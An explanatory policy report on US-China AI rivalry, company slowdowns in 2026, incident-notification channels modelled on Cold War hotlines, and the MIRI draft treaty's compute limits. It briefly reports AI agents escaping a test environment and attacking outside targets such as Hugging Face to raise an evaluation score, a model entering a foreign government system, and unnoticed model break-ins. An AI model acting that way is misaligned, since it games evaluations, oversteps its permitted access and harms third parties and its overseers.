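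These percentages come from made-up numbers, and the model assumes that a single winner takes everything. The model also doesn't include an agreement, so it doesn't show that inspections are harmful. An inspector who confirms that a rival is keeping to a limit provides the information about its conduct that states need in the assurance game. But the same inspector might reveal that the rival is closer to superintelligence than anyone thought, and in this model that knowledge increases the danger.

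### The case for staying ahead

Those who want the United States to stay ahead argue that a lead gives it time for safety work and keeps a rival from dictating terms. Amodei believes both, even though he has called for a slowdown. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to run the alignment risks that he says American companies are carefully preventing. If those projects avoided the risks, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

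Amodei also thinks the lead limits how much American companies can slow down, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed by more than the lead allows. He therefore wants to enlarge it. Under his plan, as summarised by the technology commentator Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the United States would sell China no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. It would also crack down on smuggling, remote access to chips, theft of model weights and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him, since a leader with a bigger lead can take more precautions.

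Defence is another reason to keep going. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers it the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. He expects people to need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. But he also thinks racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

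Others reject any slowdown because they think it would help China. Leavy makes this argument in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), and President Trump made much the same one in September, according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026).

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of the argument vague. A country can lead in benchmark scores, robotics, cyber defence or the number of factories that use AI, and different countries may lead in different areas. Even with a better model, a country needs minerals, energy, engineers and assembly lines to build drones. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Beijing could control it as a weapon. An overwhelming American lead might provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent, since Chinese leaders who saw their chances shrinking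 could attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort.

A plan to make the lead as large as possible and slow down only as far as it allows is also a poor opening offer. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In the game, mutual restraint might then be worth 3 to the United States but only 0.5 to China. China would prefer an open race, worth 1 − 11*p*, unless it put the risk above about 4.5%. Goldstein and Salib propose that Washington use the threat of throttling to bargain for a mutual deal, which would work if the threat made racing worth less to China. A better offer to China would also work, but the United States would have to give up some of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

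### How much time a lead buys

Estimates of the American lead range from months to years because they measure different things. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company's models were six months behind. In January 2026, Amodei said China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute, while Epoch AI's figures imply about sevenfold. A lead in chips lasts longer than a lead in models, but it does not help a developer that has stopped using its chips for training.

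If only the leading country slows down, it can delay a dangerous capability by no more than its lead in models. Suppose American developers would reach such a capability in 12 months and Chinese developers in 18. The Americans could stop for six months or work at two-thirds of their normal speed throughout. Either way, they would reach it in month 18, six months later than otherwise and at the same time as China.

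In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. He rejected a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he says today's models offer almost endless insight. If the six-month estimate is still roughly right, American companies cannot take an extra year or two on their own without falling behind. They would need a much bigger lead, or China would have to slow down too, which is a strong argument for an agreement.

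The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would maintain their pace while American ones slowed, but they might slow too if their progress depends on American models. *America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests that coordination among American companies could also slow the development of foreign open models and thus preserve the American lead, though it calls this speculation.

Many safety measures would use up very little of the United States' lead over China. Astral Codex Ten estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. It adds that most people who discuss pausing AI altogether want a mutual pause, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI's call for a treaty that China would also sign. The argument that the United States would lose to China is therefore strongest against a long halt by the United States alone, which few people propose.

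### What OpenAI and Anthropic slowed in 2026

Two American companies tried some restraint in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked several targets, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training, Axios reported. That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

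The main steps that followed were modest:

| Announced or begun | Company | What it slowed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | While smaller runs tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
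| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve the next one | 14 days |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

TechSpot describes the August measures, which OpenAI took after the July attacks and after finding that its Astra model had "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the September pause, which came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In a December post, Parekh describes what Anthropic delayed.

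Other companies did not have to stop first. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Downes (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had also argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that was missing. This corresponds to the 4 against 0 outcome in the payoff table, with companies in place of states.

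Amodei changed course in an essay on 12 September, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, with desks, badges and company laptops, and the right to publish what they found. Altman promised the same within about a day (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He had already told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other companies, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

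In a fuller statement on 13 September, reported by 凤凰网, Altman wrote that competitive pressure on the United States, however great, did not excuse recklessness or letting capabilities run ahead of alignment and monitoring. Like Amodei, he denied that pacing meant stopping. He also said that AI companies needed Washington's help with international coordination. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies.

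Amodei's essay went into more detail on China. According to Parekh, it covers four possible agreements with Beijing, from easiest to hardest. Amodei considered a ban on using AI for bioweapons feasible, and testing before release through a global standards body hard to enforce. He thought a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on Cold War strategic arms treaties, was borderline feasible, and a full pause was unlikely any time soon. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Amodei wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

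The episode shows that fear of an accident can lead a company to slow down without a promise from its rivals. It is much weaker evidence about states. The longest fixed delay was six weeks, about a quarter of a six-month lead, so nobody risked letting China take the lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier company. A company might well accept a stricter rule if it knew that its competitors had to follow it too, as the assurance game would suggest. Evaluators inside American companies can help provide that knowledge within the United States, but Wagman points out that they cannot tell Washington what a Chinese laboratory is doing, or tell Beijing what an American one is doing.

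Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that AI companies should police themselves at all, and notes that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. But OpenAI's Altman also backed the idea, and Karpf describes OpenAI as losing to Anthropic, so the wish to protect a lead cannot be the whole explanation.

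### The antitrust question

Competition law usually forbids rivals to agree to produce less or to improve their products more slowly. A joint slowdown could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety talks. Governments would not have to take part. Constantin points out that the European Union has no equivalent, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

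On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

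There is a reasonable case for their caution, since companies allowed to discuss safety in private could also use the meetings to protect profits or keep out smaller competitors. Legislation would avoid much of this problem because each company would obey the same public rule instead of making a private bargain. Amodei's November essay outlined such a law, covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. An agreement between governments could work the same way if each country wrote the limits into its own law.

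## Hotlines, incident notices and leaders' pledges

Governments that will not limit AI development can still promise to warn each other when something goes wrong. Warnings take little effort, reveal few secrets and don't require inspections. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and their presidents had made two pledges about human control of military force. The joint declaration by the American, Chinese and Russian presidents in November does not mention AI.

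### What a notice has to settle

An incident notice is a message in which one government tells another about an event that might harm or alarm it. For notices to work quickly, the governments need to agree in advance which events require one, who receives it, what it must contain and what the receiver may do with it.

A June 2026 incident shows why these details matter. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Had the service been Chinese, a rule requiring notice only of actual damage would have allowed Washington to keep quiet. A rule that also covered unauthorised access to a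 foreign government's computers would have required OpenAI to tell an American agency, which would then have had to reach a Chinese office with someone on duty who understood the problem.

If that office had received the network addresses and accounts the model used, and the time OpenAI stopped it, Chinese engineers could have checked their own logs, closed the accounts and looked for anything the model had left behind. Word that a model had malfunctioned would not have helped much on its own. In return for the details, Washington would probably want China to promise not to use them to break into similar systems elsewhere.

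### Three Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The following June, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The link used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are less likely to be misunderstood and give leaders time to think. Operators tested it around the clock. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to send anything. The memorandum reserved the link for emergencies and let each side decide what counted as one.

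In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought the United States was entering the Arab-Israeli war.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, sometimes collided, and practised attacks by aiming their weapons at each other. The agreement banned simulated attacks and required each side to warn shipping of dangerous exercises, normally three to five days ahead. After a collision, each navy passed information to the other's naval attaché, and officers from both sides met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not limit the number of warships or their weapons, and it did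 not end the confrontations. In 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Under the convention, a state must immediately notify the countries that a release of radioactive material may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must also answer their requests for more information as far as it reasonably can. The convention took effect six months after the explosion, and the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary, and governments might well want a similar exception for military AI.

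| | What triggers a message | Who receives it | What it must contain | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | A leader's judgment that there is an emergency | The other leader | Whatever the sender chooses | Reply, or adjust its own forces |
| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | A planned dangerous exercise; a collision or other incident | Ships and aircraft by radio; the other navy through its attaché | A warning of the danger; appropriate information about the incident | Keep clear; raise the incident at the yearly meeting |
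| 1986 nuclear accident convention | A release that may cross a border and affect safety there | Countries at risk and the IAEA | Time, place, nature, cause, likely course, measurements and weather | Protect its people and ask for more information |
| 2026 US-China AI channel | A "serious" incident, with no public definition | Not public | Not public | Not public |

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union may be the best model for AI. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. A similar rule for AI would require a government to report an incident and have the system involved shut down.

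Physical evidence helped all these arrangements work. Two navies both know when their ships collide, and Sweden could measure radiation that Moscow had not disclosed. But an AI incident may leave nothing that a foreign government can detect. Even the developer can miss it, in which case its government cannot report it. Anthropic, for example, took seven months to notice one of its models' break-ins.

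### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The incident channel is part of a second attempt at official talks on AI between the United States and China. In the first, the two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest.

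The delegations were badly matched. The United States sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risks. Diplomats whose job is to improve relations are unlikely to settle which model behaviours count as dangerous.

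In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The pledge has no definitions and no means of verification. It rejects letting a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself, but it does not remove the danger of a false alarm, because a president who orders a launch after an AI reports incoming missiles still formally controls the decision.

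The Geneva channel ended after the US president changed, and Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel's staffing. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue while incidents with frontier systems multiplied. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

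The process restarted in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing and the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). Secondary reports of a signed safety pact or a framework agreed in Geneva do not fit the better evidence. The dialogue had still not begun in July. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the first meeting to aim only for basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model.

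### The incident channel of September 2026

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, alongside trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence. China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). The earlier Geneva meeting was outside that mechanism.

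Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government published its own list of results, and the entries on the dialogue and the incident channel are nearly identical apart from the American "SI" label. The Chinese list schedules the next exchange "in November 2026" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026), while the White House list schedules it "by November 2026" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

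The difference in dates is probably trivial, but the label could cause trouble. The broad American definition of an "SI incident" could in principle cover anything from an escaped frontier model to a faulty film recommendation. Bessent has narrowed it to "serious" incidents, but officials would still have to decide what counts as serious while an incident is under way.

EconoTimes wrote on 17 November that the reporting criteria were still unclear, and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

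Chinese commentators had raised the same questions weeks earlier. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November. The article called for them to define serious risk and loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report. It also argued that without notices, nobody would collect the cases needed to understand how the risks develop. A penalty for failing to report would go beyond the nuclear accident convention, which has none.

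Foreign Minister Wang Yi put more stress on misuse. After the summit he said that the presidents had agreed to use the dialogue well and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)). A channel designed around misuse might focus on criminals and terrorists and leave out a model that did harm without being told to. Open models raise a further problem because anyone can download and run them. If a Chinese open model ran out of control on rented servers in Brazil, it is unclear whether Beijing would know about it or have to report it.

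Attaching AI to trade talks has advantages because Bessent and He already meet regularly and can reach their presidents. But tariff negotiators may not be the right people to receive an urgent technical warning, and either government could suspend the channel during a trade dispute. China has withheld communication before. It cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

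The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to keep relations stable beyond the two presidents' personal diplomacy (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because officers would have to decide within minutes whether a strange intrusion into a military network was an attack.

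When a reporter asked whether the US-China dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the UN to be the main channel, while keeping up exchanges with Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary in September had not listed testing as a topic.

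The clearest result concerned military force. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He described the understanding in two ways, saying that people would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" would begin without a person. The second version leaves out many smaller decisions, such as a drone's choice of target, and Bessent did not explain what makes an operation major.

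The understanding covers far more than the Lima statement but requires less human control. In Lima the presidents spoke of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Bessent spoke of a human being "involved". An officer with ten seconds to approve an AI-generated list of targets is involved but has little control. Bessent's interview is a spoken summary by one side, so the exact wording Xi accepted remains uncertain.

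Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a separate document, the Declaration toward Peace, the same day. The full English text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, covering UN reform, the supply of petroleum products, limits on the International Criminal Court, and nuclear weapons. The words "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" do not appear in it. The most relevant provision is a promise of three-way talks on reducing nuclear risks. Officials could use those talks to discuss AI in early-warning systems or in the command of nuclear forces, but the declaration does not require them to. It therefore does not commit Russia to the understanding on military AI that Bessent described.

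Trump's remarks about guardrails are weaker evidence than either. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news summary, reports that the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It adds that Trump said they shared a strong interest in superintelligence but had not discussed a definition. Given the White House's vocabulary, he may have meant AI in general. The summary does not identify any guardrail, and it is unclear whether the phrase refers to the military understanding or to something more. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His remark might mean his attitude has changed, but it does not amount to a new rule.

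Competition continued throughout. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said that rivalry would not affect the military understanding. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

It is not clear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. On 24 November, a photo caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and there seems to be no public report of a separate session by early December. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the dialogue, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the dialogue. The presidents next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year.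 Bessent has said that the two countries' leaders have never met so often in a single year (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026).

### What a warning can change

The strongest argument for these measures is that they make a mistaken war less likely. A Tsinghua expert quoted by AI Safety in China warns that one country could take another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Suppose an AI agent running on Chinese servers breaks into the control system of an American port, and American officials at first see a 30% chance that Beijing ordered it. Suppose also that Beijing would promptly send a notice after 80% of genuine accidents, and would falsely claim an accident after 20% of deliberate attacks. If a notice arrives, then:

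chance of an attack = (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10%

The notice cuts the estimate by two-thirds, which might be enough to stop a retaliatory strike. But if no notice arrives, the estimate rises to about 63%, because the channel leads officials to expect to hear about accidents. If the Chinese company doesn't know what its agent is doing, the Americans could therefore be more confident in the wrong conclusion than they would be without the channel.

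Governments can reduce that danger by using the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings, and by promising to answer quickly. They also need a reason to believe the answers. If an attacker would claim an accident as often as an innocent government would report one, a notice would leave the estimate at 30%. Details the receiver can check, such as the agent's accounts and the time of its shutdown, would make a false notice harder to sustain.

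Governments and companies may be reluctant to report an incident because a notice could embarrass them, expose a company to lawsuits and show a rival how capable the escaped model is. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. This would make reporting easier but might leave out what the receiver most needs to know.

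Regular use of these channels would help. The Tsinghua expert considers a broad framework between the two countries unrealistic and prefers narrow steps, including technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, a common vocabulary and joint exercises in responding to an AI emergency. An exercise could quickly show that nobody knows whom to call, or that the two sides mean different things by "loss of control". The yearly naval meetings after 1972 let officers settle such matters before another collision happened. The AI dialogue will need officials who stay in their posts across administrations if it is to outlast the Geneva talks.

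None of these measures limits AI development. A government could report an escaped model and approve a much larger training run the next day without breaking a promise. Incident notices also do little to build the confidence that mutual restraint requires, because they describe accidents and not what a rival is training. They help only while people can still act on them. Engineers warned about an escape by one of today's agents would have time to close accounts and disconnect servers, but if a superintelligence escaped, there might be nothing useful they could do.

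Incident notices could still help governments agree on limits later. Wagman's proposal for a pause depends on both governments recognising the same warning signs, and a shared record of incidents would give them real cases to argue over. Abiri wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. That would move the talks from reporting failures to preventing them, but a rule about release would not cover a model that escapes during training.

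## Limits on training and research

Limits on training take effect before there is a model that could be released or escape. The MIRI draft agreement, the most detailed proposal, would cap the computation used in a training run, require large clusters of AI chips to be kept in monitored buildings, and stop some kinds of research. Other proposals would forbid particular abilities, take effect only once agreed warning signs appear, or slow development without halting it.

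Each country that joined the MIRI agreement would promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. For legal purposes, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No developer can safely test for that, so the agreement would presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company could not defend itself by explaining that it broke the limits for another purpose, such as improving its translation software.

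### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft has four numerical limits:

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | The developer needs approval and must accept monitoring |
| Post-training | 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |
| Any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

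Post-training is any training, such as reinforcement learning, that follows a model's first large run. For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, all further training counts as post-training. Many of those models would already be over the 10²⁴ ceiling, and anyone can download the weights of some of them. Scher and colleagues think governments couldn't stop people from using these models but could prevent large modifications.

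A university that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP would have to report the run in advance, submit its code, estimate the total computation and give the agreement's technical body supervised access to the training data. An American and a Chinese inspector would each have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an official whitelist. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

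An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It treats 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval, although the agency can give itself more time. The November 2025 draft has no such default, so a Chinese inspector could block an American project by not signing, and vice versa.

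The limit on clusters applies to memory as well as speed, to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small sites. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed it if they were in the same building. Governments would have 120 days to register all larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, much as companies already rent computers in the cloud. Chip production could continue under monitoring, but the two leading governments could cap the number of AI chips made each year.

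The research rules cover four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase capabilities or reduce the compute needed
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or evade the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would classify each restricted project as either "controlled", meaning it could continue under supervision, or "prohibited". Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

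### A worked example

Engineers usually call a model's weights parameters and its fragments of text tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens needs:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just over the ceiling. The run would be legal with 2.3 trillion tokens if both inspectors approved it. If the model already existed, its owner could post-train it on about 240 billion tokens before reaching 10²³ FLOP. This limit is much tighter for larger models, allowing only about 17 billion tokens for one that uses a trillion parameters at every step.

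The cluster limit is meant to make a secret run impractically slow. At 40% of their peak speed, sixteen H100s manage about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues make a more cautious calculation, in which the chips use faster 8-bit arithmetic and achieve 50% of their peak:

| Training compute | Time on 16 H100s at 40% use | Time by the drafters' calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7.3 days |
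| 10²³ FLOP | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |

Few people would wait two to five years for one training run, but the limit on post-training looks much weaker. Someone could download a powerful open model, buy 16 H100s for around $500,000 and exceed the limit of 10²³ FLOP in two and a half to six months on chips that nobody has to monitor. Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, which would double these times but make it harder to find every cluster.

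The definitions also leave it unclear whether several runs on the same model count together. A developer could try to split a large post-training job into a series of runs just under 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would see each run and could refuse it, but runs below 10²² FLOP would not need their approval.

### Current models against these limits

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI could still train it under the MIRI draft, with permission. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model estimated to have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI, which is more than ten times the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that ceiling.

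Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, but the size of their data centres gives a rough idea. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At 40% use, it would pass the 10²² FLOP mark in about 20 seconds and the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in about 36 minutes. A month-long run there would use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling, so developers could no longer legally train anything like a current frontier model.

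People could keep using existing models, though, so the agreement would freeze general AI at the level it had reached when governments signed. Delay would also make the compute limit less effective. If better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in November 2027 would produce a model as capable as one that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in November 2025, when MIRI published the draft. The limit is low enough to leave some margin for this, but by the draft's reasoning, negotiators who started in 2027 would probably need lower limits.

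### Two governments with a veto each

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which would set policy, adopt the budget, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term. Both would have to agree to every decision. The technical body would do the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs, classifying research and testing permitted models. It could also change the thresholds, but either government could veto a change.

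This makes the limits hard to loosen under commercial pressure, but it can also make them hard to tighten. If researchers discovered a training method that made training runs of 10²³ FLOP dangerous, the head of the technical body could lower the ceiling immediately, but the new ceiling would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. A government whose companies were about to benefit from the method could restore the old ceiling by not approving the new one.

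The earlier version of the text had a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A majority could decide most questions, so neither the United States nor China could block a tighter limit alone. But those two countries have the most to lose from being outvoted and might never join on those terms. Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council because they think it can act faster and reflects who holds power over AI.

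### From confidence-building to a full halt

The staged version would begin with promises that are easy to make. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections, and each government would start tracking its own chips and research. In the second, officials would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before major training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test ways to verify compliance before the full agreement took effect.

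Two further stages cover what happens during and after the halt. Researchers would work on alignment while governments prepared for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. Development of superintelligence could begin once they had solved these problems. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, including years of proven success in alignment research and a globally monitored project to develop superintelligence.

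The incident channel of September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but the governments have not combined it with advance notice of training runs. Adding that notice would be a useful next step because it would give each side some experience of reporting compute before either had to accept a ceiling. The weakness of the staged path is that each stage would take time to negotiate, and frontier models would keep improving until the limits took effect.

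### Other designs

The main alternatives restrict different things:

| Design | What it would stop | What it would cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on compute and research | Training of more capable general models | The benefits of those models, and some scientific freedom | Better algorithms, secret work or heavier use of existing models |
| Bans on named capabilities | Specific dangers, such as AI that copies itself without permission | Little for most developers | Tests miss the ability, or find it only after training |
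| Prohibition until there is consensus | Superintelligence itself | Depends on where governments draw the line | Developers approach superintelligence without officially pursuing it |
| Shared warning signs | Chosen kinds of development, once a sign appears | Little until then | The sign appears too late, or governments dispute it |
| Jointly slowed pace | Nothing for good, but dangerous capabilities arrive later | Benefits arrive later too | Safety research does not catch up in the time gained |
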